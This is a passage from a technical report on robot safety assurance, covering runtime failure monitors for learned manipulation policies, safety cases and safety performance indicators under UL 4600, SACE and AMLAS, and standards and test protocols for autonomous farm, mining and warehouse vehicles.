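A runtime monitor checks the policy while it runs and raises an alarm if the run seems likely to fail. Many methods compare successive plans, since a policy plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. If the plans contradict each other, the policy is probably behaving erratically. Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024 and described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines this check with a vision-language model that detects when the robot is making no progress. It detected more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tests.

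Other methods use the policy's internal signals. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to recognise failure from those of a vision-language-action model. On simulated tasks absent from the monitor's training, its average area under the ROC curve was 78%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Monitoring matters most on unfamiliar tasks, because policies at the time succeeded in only 30–60% of them, compared with 80–90% of familiar ones.

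Researchers also disagree about how to combine warning signs. Römer and colleagues' method raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain, since a policy can often cope with a new scene. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises one if either the internal signals look unfamiliar or successive plans conflict. This rule can catch failures that show only one sign, but either sign can also cause a false alarm. In real-robot tests, its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 1.00 for one policy on a kitchen task to 0.63 for another policy on a task with cups. A good result for one policy and task is therefore weak evidence about another.

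The monitor also needs an alarm threshold. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, set theirs using 19 successful runs for each of four surgery-like tasks. Their monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change after each command, and gives a high score when the actual view is unlikely. The threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. When the 20 runs are ranked by their highest scores, a new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

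This method, called conformal prediction, thus limits false alarms to 5%. With *N* calibration runs, the lowest limit it can support is 1/(*N* + 1), so a 1% limit requires 99 runs, which an integrator could complete in a day or two. But the method doesn't limit missed failures, and its limit on false alarms applies only while conditions stay the same as during calibration.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

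In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on two simulated policies. One monitor only measures how long the gripper has gone without moving appreciably. The following table compares its results with those of the surgical monitor.

| Monitor | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
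| The same, average of four trained versions | 93.4% | 4.7% |
| The same design, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT policy | 87.9% | 7.3% |
| The same monitor, π0.5 policy | 51.9% | 7.0% |

The surgical results come from 320 failed and 80 successful runs. They are encouraging, but the researchers caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by opening the gripper. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 98.7% of these failures but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. It raised false alarms in two of the 80 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The poor result with the fixed camera suggests that repositioning a camera can matter as much as changing the algorithm.

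Changed conditions can make the alarm threshold unreliable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds for 5% false alarms, but a monitor modelled on SAFE produced 26.5% on new data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. SAFE's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.41 with one policy and 0.75 with another. Both scores were lower than the 0.73 and 0.77 that predicting failure every time would have achieved.

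Rajaprakash and colleagues then added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, but for one policy the monitor still did worse than a constant alarm. A robot maker should therefore recalibrate the monitor at each site and include the triggering conditions the maker already knows in the calibration data.

### Whether an alarm comes in time

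Huang and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.98 seconds between the start of a failure and the alarm. The average ranged from 0.07 seconds for some failures to 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels about 25 centimetres in 0.98 seconds, so the monitor can't replace a protective stop beside a person.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether the robot could still complete the task when the alarm came. They returned simulated runs to many earlier points, then either let the policy continue or made the arm back off first. Only 34 of one policy's 66 failures had any point from which one of these responses had at least an even chance of success. The last such point came at a median of step 64 of 220, but the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

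They also calculated when stopping and restarting takes more time than it saves. Under their assumptions, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would lose time overall if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. This calculation counts lost time and not injuries, so it does not set a limit for safety. If a missed failure could cut somebody's hand, a far higher false-alarm rate would be worthwhile.

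All 262 failures in that study were runs that exceeded the time limit, so the results provide little evidence about sudden dangers such as a dropped knife. The results also make detection look easier than it is, because counting the steps in each completed run was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly.

Suppose a parcel arm makes 60 runs an hour and one run in 1,000 becomes hazardous. Without a monitor, a hazardous run would occur about every 17 hours. A monitor that detected 95.6% of hazardous runs in time would extend the interval to about 380 hours. At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it would also interrupt the arm with three false alarms every two hours, or about 25 for each real hazard, and staff might start to ignore it. The arm would still need its light curtain, because even PL b corresponds to at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, far more than 380.

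## Safety cases and safety performance indicators for robot fleets

A certified stop circuit, a failure monitor and 3,000 hours without an injury each support only part of the conclusion that a robot is safe. In a safety case, the maker explains how the parts fit together. It has three kinds of content:

- **Claims** are statements that can be true or false, such as "the robot slows down for people in its path".
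- **Arguments** give the reasons why a broad claim follows from narrower ones.
- **Evidence**, such as test results and maintenance records, supports the narrowest claims directly.

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tree also records the context and assumptions of each claim, and that the argument holds only while the context and assumptions hold. Regulations and standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

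A benchmark score is evidence for a safety claim, not the claim itself. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that a safety claim about a manipulator specify the robot's body, gripper, sensors, workspace and object types. A 97% success rate on simulated tabletop tasks supports a claim about a real gripper handling real boxes only if the maker can argue that the two situations are alike.

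### How UL 4600 works

UL states that UL 4600 contains no performance criteria, acceptable risk levels or rules for ethical release decisions, and that it doesn't require any particular technology. The developer chooses the limits and has to defend them in the safety case.

UL 4600 instead specifies which topics the safety case must address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard's core as 13 chapters of numbered clauses. The standard grades the "prompt elements" under these clauses as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and uses a fifth label, "pitfall", for mistakes to avoid. For example, it highly recommends measuring the company's safety culture, and it requires a developer who updates the software to consider whether the safety indicators need updating too.

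An independent assessor checks the case but may work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a main contributor to the standard, the assessor mostly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts in the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The developer does not have to publish the case, and the assessment report gives only the degree of conformity.

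After release, the developer has to collect field data, compare them with the claims and correct whatever turns out to be wrong.

### Prompts for any machine and prompts for roads

The first edition of UL 4600 does not separate prompts specific to road vehicles from general ones, so a robot maker has to sort them. Software updates, tool qualification, data integrity, maintenance, field feedback and damage by people are relevant to any autonomous machine. UL 4600 covers foreseeable abuse and physical attacks on sensors, so a technician taping over a scanner belongs in the safety case, even though ISO 21448 excludes it.

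Other topics need adapting for robots. In UL 4600, the subject of the safety case is the "item", which may include infrastructure and services as well as the vehicle. For a warehouse robot, the item could include ceiling cameras, the wireless network and the staff who replace gripper pads. Prompts about pedestrians can be rewritten for pickers, but those about platoons, cyclists and passengers who request a destination have little use indoors.

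The maker also has to add topics that hardly arise with road vehicles, such as dropped loads, sharp tools and falls. UL expects additions, since it describes its lists as non-exhaustive. The scope excludes the risk that a human supervisor adds or removes, which leaves a gap for robots supervised by remote staff.

### Two methods from York

UL 4600 provides criteria for judging a safety case but no template to follow. The University of York has published two methods with reusable argument patterns that are not specific to cars. SACE covers a whole autonomous machine, and AMLAS covers a component that uses machine learning.

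*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top claim into two parts, that the machine is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. The supporting arguments come from eight stages, which cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the context, and verification.

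SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. For example, the warehouse robot might be carrying shelves along an aisle while a worker crouches beside a pallet, and the robot decides to keep its speed. SACE also covers how finely to specify an ODD. In its example of an office delivery robot, listing "doors" is too coarse because lidar may not detect a glass one. By the same reasoning, "pickers" is too coarse if posture affects detection.

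The method's stage on out-of-context operation is especially useful for robots. Sensor readings are late and imprecise, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend operating within a smaller domain than the one the maker has assured. They also warn against relying on people to take over quickly, citing drivers who needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily. A robot that calls an operator should therefore reach a safe state first. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts the method to trains that are still at the concept stage.

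AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. They resemble the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, but each stage also ends with a pattern for that part of the safety argument. Paterson and colleagues report uses in a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian emergency brake and medical software. During deployment of a prostate cancer tool, users found hazards that nobody had identified during design, and the team revised its hazard analysis.

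AMLAS suits a person detector better than a policy that moves a robot arm. It deals mainly with supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer, and with conventional networks rather than generative AI. Many vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations, which is a form of supervised learning, but they start from large generative models.

For policies that learn by trial and error, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan written by an independent team. The data comes from a simulator, which must therefore reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating environment. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps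 in unsafe zones. A third requirement seems to permit a collision in one mission out of ten. These numbers illustrate the method, and a warehouse would not accept that collision rate.

SACE covers only the work before deployment and does not address the extra risks of several robots working together. A fleet in service therefore needs another way to check whether the safety case's claims are still true.

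### What counts as a safety performance indicator

Ratiu and colleagues quote UL 4600's definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a "metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim". The claim must belong to the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that "evidence" means measurement, so a calculated failure rate does not qualify. A metric without a threshold or a claim is not an SPI either.

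If *m* is the measured value and *t* the highest value allowed, then:

*m > t ⇒ the claim is false*

A claim can be false even while *m* stays below *t*, because an SPI detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. When *m* is a rate, exceeding *t* may not mean the claim is false, since a good robot can exceed the threshold by chance over a short period.

SPIs differ from three more familiar tools:

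- **Productivity measures.** Picks per hour may matter greatly to the customer, but it isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.
- **Runtime monitors.** A monitor watches one robot and may stop it within a second. An SPI tests a claim, often with weeks of data from many robots, and crossing its threshold may require no immediate action by any single robot.
- **Accident counts.** A count becomes an SPI once it has a threshold and a claim, but it is a lagging indicator, which reveals a problem after the harm. Leading indicators, such as missed detections, give earlier warning. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

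The right threshold depends on the rest of the system. A camera that misses 1% of people may be adequate on a robot that also has a good laser scanner but unacceptable on one that doesn't.

### The 2024 argument pattern

Ratiu and colleagues, several of them at Volkswagen companies, noticed that users of SPIs rarely explain why the indicators should keep a system safe. They therefore wrote that explanation as a safety argument of its own. The top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life, and it has three branches:

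1. **Definition.** The SPIs cover every kind of incident and near miss, the leading ones give enough warning, and all important parts of the safety case have some. The company updates them whenever the product changes.
2. **Collection and analysis.** The company receives the data reliably, looks for the cause of each violation and finishes before the risk grows too large.
3. **Response.** The company corrects the safety case and its indicators, restricts operation, or changes the system. Restrictions range from a lower speed to grounding the fleet.

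Next, they raised 11 "challenge claims" against their own argument. For example, perhaps no set of SPIs is sufficient in an open environment, or a response may come too late. Because nobody can settle such doubts in advance, they proposed eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the SPIs themselves work. One detects a loss that occurs without a warning from any lower-level SPI. Others detect a second violation that occurs before analysis of the first is complete, a violation without an identifiable cause, and violations that continue after a fix.

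The pattern needs little change for robots because its structure does not depend on roads. The proposal is well reasoned but has no field results. Ratiu and colleagues call it initial work and had not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

### A worked case for a mobile robot with an arm

An example fleet has 20 mobile robots, each with an arm, in a parts warehouse. The top claim of its safety case is: "In this warehouse, the robots are acceptably safe while they pick boxes of up to 5 kilograms and carry them at up to 2 metres per second." "Acceptably safe" means at most one serious injury in 10 million robot-hours. The ODD follows Negri's *Runtime Safety Engineering*, with added limits on what the arm may lift.

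The following table gives four subclaims. All thresholds are illustrative.

| Subclaim | Evidence before release | SPI | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people within braking distance | Staged tests with crouching and partly hidden people | Missed detections | 1 per 1,000 encounters |
| The arm holds what it lifts | Trials with each type of box and worn gripper pads | Drops | 1 per 1,000 lifts |
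| A protective stop leaves nobody in danger | Stops from every phase of the task | Stops that left a hazard | 1 per 100 stops |
| The robot works at normal speed only inside the ODD | Tests at the limits of light, floor and load | Time outside the ODD at normal speed | 1 minute per 100 hours |

**Missed detections.** The threshold follows from the injury limit. With the probabilities in the earlier warehouse example, the robots are allowed to fail to slow down for a person at most once in 10,000 hours. At five encounters an hour, one miss per 1,000 encounters means one miss in 200 hours. The laser scanner therefore has to protect people in at least 98% of these misses, and in more if drops and other hazards use up part of the injury limit. The count of misses has to come from an independent record, such as ceiling video.

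A load sensor in the robot's wrist can count drops automatically, which is better than relying on staff to report them. Each drop should be logged with its height and whether anybody stood nearby, because a box that falls on a foot is more serious than one that slips two centimetres onto a shelf.

**Stops that left a hazard.** *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot with a formally verified function that stops it near obstacles. It warns that the robot may stop in a hazardous place, and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states and recovery. In the warehouse, a robot could stop in front of a fire exit or while holding a box above somebody's bench. A person has to judge whether a stop left a hazard, for example from a photograph the robot takes after each one.

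**Time outside the ODD.** Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles a departure from the ODD when there is no human operator. The consultancy Exponent (2026) gives the example of a robot validated for warehouse aisles but not for loading docks. That departure is easy to detect with a map. But if a robot fails to notice that the light is too dim for its ODD, it will report no time outside the ODD even though it has left it. Fixed light meters would provide an independent check.

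### Crossing a threshold in one robot and across the fleet

Suppose the robots each make 2,500 lifts a week. At the threshold, each robot would drop an average of 2.5 boxes a week, and the fleet would drop 50.

In one week, robot 7 drops eight boxes, while the other 19 robots drop 20 in total. A robot exactly at the threshold would drop eight or more in only about 0.4% of weeks. But with 20 such robots, at least one would do so in about 8% of weeks, so the result calls for inspecting robot 7, not shutting down the fleet. The site manager takes it out of service, and a technician finds worn gripper pads. The fleet's rate is 0.56 per 1,000 lifts, so the fleet still meets its SPI. But the safety case rests on the assumption that technicians replace pads before they wear out. The maker has to correct that part of the case, shorten the maintenance interval and check the pads on the other robots.

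A month later, the maker releases a new policy, and each robot drops three or four boxes in a week. No single robot's count is unusual, because a robot exactly at the threshold would drop four or more in about a quarter of weeks. But the fleet drops 70 in total, and a fleet at the threshold would drop at least that many in less than 1% of weeks, so the subclaim about holding boxes has almost certainly become false. The response has to cover the whole fleet. The maker could restore the old version, or lower the maximum lifting height while engineers look for the cause. If drops return to the old rate after the rollback, the update probably caused the increase.

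After a serious injury, the operator should stop the fleet until somebody understands the cause, without waiting for such statistics. The injury could be bad luck, but the limit allows only one in 10 million hours, which 20 robots running 80 hours a week would take about 120 years to log. If all four SPIs were within their thresholds at the time, this is the situation for which Ratiu and colleagues designed their first meta-SPI. For example, a box might have stuck out from the gripper and hit a passer-by whom the robot had detected correctly. The maker would then need a new subclaim about the space the load occupies, with its own indicator.

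### Confirmation bias

The writers of a safety case set out to show that a product they want to sell is safe, which creates a risk of confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among four published criticisms. The other three are a lack of guidance on making good arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture, and poor treatment of uncertainty.

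The usual remedy is to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) advises developers to search for them systematically and record them, much as they record hazards. It also describes a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. In the warehouse, a defeater for the claim about detection might be that the software reviewing the ceiling video misses the same crouching workers as the robot. The SPI would then stay low however many of these workers the robot missed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as another doubt to consider.

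A different remedy is to build the argument from analyses designed to find problems. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) does this with STPA and two older methods, on the grounds that analysts who use them try to show that hazards exist. This helps with the choice of evidence, but the analysts may still belong to the team that wants to ship the robot. External reviewers are a good defence, but UL 4600 does not require them, and *Assurance 2.0* notes that they usually get involved late and only occasionally.

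### Weak evidence in a tidy argument

A clear diagram can make thin evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the maker is 95% confident in each of the four subclaims. In the worst case, the four 5% chances of error add up, so its confidence that all four are true may be only 80%. That figure doesn't include the chance that a subclaim is missing from the list. An auditor who checks the diagram for completeness and traceability could still miss this accumulated doubt.

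*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the maker check whether each hazard rated intolerable in the risk assessment has a barrier that works independently of the learned policy, such as a safety-rated stop or a mechanical limit. Where there is none, the safety argument depends on the policy. In the parts warehouse, the scanner is an independent barrier against collisions. No such barrier prevents the arm from dropping a box, so the maker needs either much better evidence about grasping or a rule that keeps people away from the arm while it lifts.

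Makers can also limit their safety claims to specific parts of the system, as the group on nuclear robots recommended at a workshop described in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025). A narrow claim about a stop function is easier to support than a broad one about a policy, but it leaves more of the risk for somebody else to address.

### SPIs in small fleets

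SPIs take longer to detect a problem when the events they count are rare. Suppose the robots' true miss rate rises to two per 1,000 encounters, twice the threshold. To have a 90% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is at the threshold, the maker needs data from about 13,000 encounters. Each robot has 400 encounters a week, so the fleet of 20 gathers enough data in under two weeks. A customer with three robots would need 11 weeks, and might install a new policy before getting a result.

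A small operator should therefore rely on indicators that track frequent events, such as drops and late stops, and investigate individual misses without waiting for statistically significant results. The robot maker can also combine data from several customers, subject to the limits on pooling. SPIs are still useful to small fleets as a record of what the maker assumed, but they give little assurance that a rare danger has not increased.

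### Conformity with product law

A different objection is that, under European Union machinery law, an argued case cannot replace showing that a machine meets listed safety requirements. Manufacturers usually show this with the help of recognised standards, as the maker of the fenceless industrial arm MR-1 did. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* reports that the Finnish subsidiary of the certifier SGS certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and that it carries the CE mark.

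Authorities also differ on assurance cases, which include safety cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites a NASA report that describes them as the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft systems, whereas the European aviation agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them. The paper also points to a German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, for autonomous machines under the EU's outgoing Machinery Directive.

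The objection shows that a safety case cannot replace conformity work, but a maker can combine the two by turning each legal requirement into a claim and attaching the certificates as evidence. Certificates for the MR-1's stop functions would support a subclaim about stopping. If the arm later ran a learned policy, the safety case would show that no certificate supported the subclaim about holding boxes.

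### Use by robot makers

Public safety cases from robot makers are hard to find. UL 4600 does not require publication, so this scarcity is only weak evidence that makers don't write them. The services offered to robot makers are better evidence. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* praises safety cases as one of the disciplines that carmakers can pass on. But the company lists UL 4600 only under automotive, while under robotics it lists UL 3115, IEC 61508 at SIL 2 and ISO 13849 at PL d.

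UL Solutions certifies AI-based products against UL 3115, an "outline of investigation". According to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, the outline is meant for products that established standards do not yet cover, and products that meet it may carry the UL Mark. It dates from 31 October 2025, and certificates last three years with yearly checks, according to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*. UL Solutions lists robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness among the qualities it assesses.

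UL Solutions promised "testing and assessments" in the launch announcement, but in a later interview it described its current services as document review without physical testing. Reviewers can learn from documents that a maker never tested wet boxes, but not how often the arm drops them. In a safety case, a UL 3115 certificate could therefore be evidence about the development process, but not for any of the four subclaims about the parts warehouse.

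Amazon's plans come closer to SPIs. Each of the live safety figures in Negri's proposed design has a metric and a threshold for investigation. To turn them into SPIs, Amazon would have to link each one to a claim in a safety case, so that an investigator would know which part of the argument had failed.

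## Farm, mining and warehouse vehicles as intermediate cases

Amazon's warehouse robot is one of a wider group of machines that fall between cars and robot arms. Driverless tractors, mining trucks and warehouse trucks steer, brake and detect obstacles as cars do, but regulators mostly treat them as machinery, and they work on private sites where the owner can decide who enters. An automotive concept that fails for these vehicles is unlikely to work for an arm. If it does work for them, engineers still have to check whether its success depends on something an arm lacks.

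In the European Union, tractors have their own regulation and other farm vehicles come under the Machinery Directive. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) note in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* that neither law deals with autonomous vehicles. The Machinery Regulation, which will replace the directive, is the first EU law to include "autonomous mobile machinery". The term means mobile machinery that ensures its essential safety functions in its working area without constant operator involvement.

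### Farm machines and ISO 18497

ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) is a series of four standards, ISO 18497-1 to 18497-4, on machine design, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. The committee did not adopt carmakers' six levels of driving automation because farm machines vary too much for the levels to determine safety requirements. The series does not cover forestry or public roads.

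Part 2, on obstacle protection, comes close to SOTIF without using the term. ISO states there that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and that both the manufacturer and the operator need to know its limits. Designers have to guard against failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it or locating it wrongly. The standard gives 28 example causes of these errors. The following table sorts some of the causes by the definitions in ISO 21448. ISO 18497-2 does not classify them this way.

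| Cause in ISO 18497-2 | Class under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|
| Crops, dust or fog hide a person | Triggering condition |
| Uneven ground tilts the laser beam into the soil or the sky | Triggering condition |
| A person is as warm as the surroundings, so a thermal sensor misses them | Triggering condition |
| Training or validation left the model inadequate | Functional insufficiency |
| Other software on the same processor delays detection | Performance insufficiency |
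| The power supply is erratic | Fault |
| The machine takes passable grass for an obstacle | Neither, unless the needless stop endangers somebody |

A farm engineer can therefore start a search for triggering conditions from a published list, which an engineer working on robot arms cannot do. Part 2 also requires designers to restrict adjustments beyond the manufacturer's limits, so a farmer should not be able to lower the sensor's sensitivity to avoid stops for tall grass.

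The list does not specify how many misses are acceptable, and Part 2 leaves detailed requirements for verification and validation to other documents, such as future standards for particular machines. Designers can still address some causes by calculation. Suppose a tall crop hides a person until the tractor is three metres away, and the tractor reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second it needs 3.75 metres to stop, so it would hit the person. Below about 2.6 metres per second it would stop in time. A speed limit that depends on crop height is a functional restriction of the kind ISO 21448 describes, like limiting a car's speed in fog.

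Part 3 covers systems that keep a machine inside its operating zone, but not the choice of the zone itself. In the European edition, ISO compares the text with the requirements of the outgoing Machinery Directive and marks the reliability of control systems as covered, but stopping, stability and ejected objects as "not covered". A maker who follows Part 3 to keep a mower inside its field would still have to show separately that the mower won't throw stones out of the field.

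The main text on verification and validation in Part 4 fills about four pages. Annexes add 25 pages of example test procedures, and others cover test objects, weather and the physical properties of people. All the annexes are informative, so a maker may choose other tests.

### Mines and ISO 17757

The mining standard, ISO 17757, is broader. According to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, it covers the site's supporting systems and infrastructure as well as the machines. It is a type-C standard, which means it sets requirements for one group of machines and takes precedence over more general standards. An industry group and a working group from Western Australia contributed mining experience to the first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017).

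The perception chapter in the second edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) lists four risks and failure modes: missed or late detection, detection of an object that isn't there, wrong location and misclassification. False detections matter more for a mining truck than for a warehouse robot, since a loaded truck that brakes hard on a wet slope may skid. Positioning, the digital terrain map, navigation and the task planner have their own chapters. The second edition added a clause on conformity assessment and an 11-page form for checking a system against the requirements. ISO confirmed in 2024 that this edition remains current.

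Much of the protection in a mine comes from controlling who enters. ISO 17757 has a chapter on access to the autonomous zone and annexes on commissioning and change management, and it covers a system for stopping all machines at once. Controlling access can greatly reduce risk. The warehouse robot with a 98% detection rate missed one person every ten hours. If a mining truck with the same detection rate met somebody on foot only once every 10,000 hours, it would miss one person every 500,000 hours.

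The truck's perception would be no better than the robot's, so the whole gain would come from the gate. That gain can disappear temporarily, for instance when a repair crew goes out to a broken-down truck. Failing to detect a person is also far more serious in a mine. A 400-tonne truck at 10 metres per second has 20 million joules of kinetic energy, compared with 600 for the AMR in the earlier example, so almost any collision with a person would be fatal. A good safety record in a mine is therefore strong evidence that keeping people out works, but weak evidence of how well the trucks detect them.

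### Warehouse trucks, ISO 3691-4 and R15.08

ISO 3691-4 is the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes many AMRs. It requires the trucks to detect people in their path, and testers check this with standard test pieces, much as they do for laser scanners. Such a test provides little evidence that a classifier can tell a crouching worker from a carton.

The American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* describes this term as including both AMRs and automated guided vehicles, which follow fixed routes. The standard builds on two older American standards, one for industrial robots and one for guided vehicles, and has requirements for control functions, presence-sensing devices and the robot's attachments. It is therefore a natural starting point for the maker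 of an arm on a mobile base.

The same paper's risk assessment for a wheeled robot on a building site in Montreal illustrates how the machinery method can overlook performance limits. The researchers rated the collision risk at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, then lowered it to 1 after adding obstacle sensors and a safety distance. The assessment doesn't include a detection rate, so a sensor that missed one worker in ten would have led to the same reduction as one that missed one in a million. The researchers do recommend testing the measures in staged scenarios on site, which could expose a very bad sensor.

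### Direct attempts to apply SOTIF

Some engineers have used ISO 21448 on these vehicles, although it covers only road vehicles. Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025), in *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF Analysis for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, adapt it because, they note, off-highway vehicles have no SOTIF standard of their own. They analyse faults under ISO 19014, the functional safety standard for earth-moving machinery, and IEC 61508. They analyse functional insufficiencies and human misuse under ISO 21448. To plan the tests, they break each hazardous event down into the steps that lead to harm, then calculate the probability of harm and compare it with the acceptance criterion.

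This division of labour needs no new concepts, which suggests that SOTIF can be added to machinery standards without replacing them. However, the paper's method relies on probabilities that may be guesses, even if the method itself is complete. Carmakers can use traffic statistics to estimate how often a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, but few sites have the data to estimate how often somebody walks behind an excavator.

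Lee, Schätzle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a monitor for the cameras of farm machines, which they describe in *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (2024). The monitor estimates how confidently a camera can perform a specific detection task from its current images. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the monitor can alert the operator or trigger a protective action.

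Lee and colleagues report a validation accuracy of about 90%, which is the share of images whose conditions the monitor judged correctly, not the share of people the machine detected. This accuracy also depends on the mix of good and poor images. If 50 of 1,000 images were too poor to use, a monitor that called every image good would be right 95% of the time while catching none of the poor ones. A monitor that was right about 90% of the time on each kind would flag 45 of the poor images, miss five and raise 95 false alarms, so about two in three of its alarms would be false.

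In 2025 the same group presented further work on the monitor. MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, reports in its notice *ICRA 2025* that the monitor was about 98% accurate in predefined hazardous scenarios involving dirt, raindrops or fog on the lens. The two figures do not establish that the monitor improved, because the predefined scenarios may be easier than the earlier images. MIRMI also says the team had difficulty producing realistic bad images and modelling how image quality affects the detector. In SOTIF terms, the monitor covers known triggering conditions that degrade the image. A child lying in plain view in a posture missing from the training data would not change the image quality, so the monitor would probably miss the problem. A related paper by Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, addresses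 the wider problem of whether the inputs in use still suit the perception system.

Developers can also compare remedies before they build anything. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) represents the robot, its perception system and the people nearby as three state machines. The program PRISM calculates how much each design reduces the risk, such as one with a better and more expensive object detector or one with a more elaborate warning system.

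Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 2% of people in the robot's path and 10% of those people fail to step aside. One encounter in 500 then ends in contact. Halving either percentage reduces this to one in 1,000, so the cheaper remedy is better if it works for the people the detector misses. An alarm that sounds only after the robot has detected somebody gives those people no warning. Only a signal that is always on, such as a flashing beacon, could help them, and it would not wake a picker asleep in the grass.

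### Test protocols for field robots

Piovaccari and colleagues at the University of Bologna compared two sets of tests for field robots. They found no internationally recognised certification process, although Japan and France had developed protocols.

The Japanese protocols cover tractors and rice transplanters that an operator supervises from in or near the field. For tractors, testers place three standard obstacles in front of the machine and three behind it, in a warning zone and a hazard zone. The tractor has to warn people nearby and stop without contact. Testing whether it detects obstacles as it starts is optional, which is surprising because a worker may be kneeling beside a parked machine. The main test for a transplanter is whether it stays inside the paddy field when it meets a simulated ridge.

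France's ARPA protocols have four parts:

- **ARPA 1:** the robot has to detect a standard obstacle ahead or to the side, give an alarm and stop.
- **ARPA 2:** the stationary robot has to detect the obstacle in a chamber with artificial fog and rain. Testers first make a run without the obstacle, which can reveal whether the weather alone sets off the sensor.
- **ARPA 3:** the robot has to stay inside an irregular, whale-shaped field, even when its assigned path crosses the edge.
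- **ARPA 4:** the robot has to stop for a heated child dummy that stands or lies in a field or between orchard rows.

The Japanese tests treat a person as one more obstacle, since the standard obstacle represents a seated human body. The French tests are closer to SOTIF because they introduce triggering conditions such as rain, a small body and a lying posture. Both sets of tests are better at exposing a bad detector than at confirming that a detector is good. A robot that stopped for the dummy in all 30 independent runs could still miss almost 10% of children (at 95% confidence). The weather tests and the child tests also don't overlap, so a robot could pass all four parts and still fail to see a child in fog.

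### UL 4600 and mining

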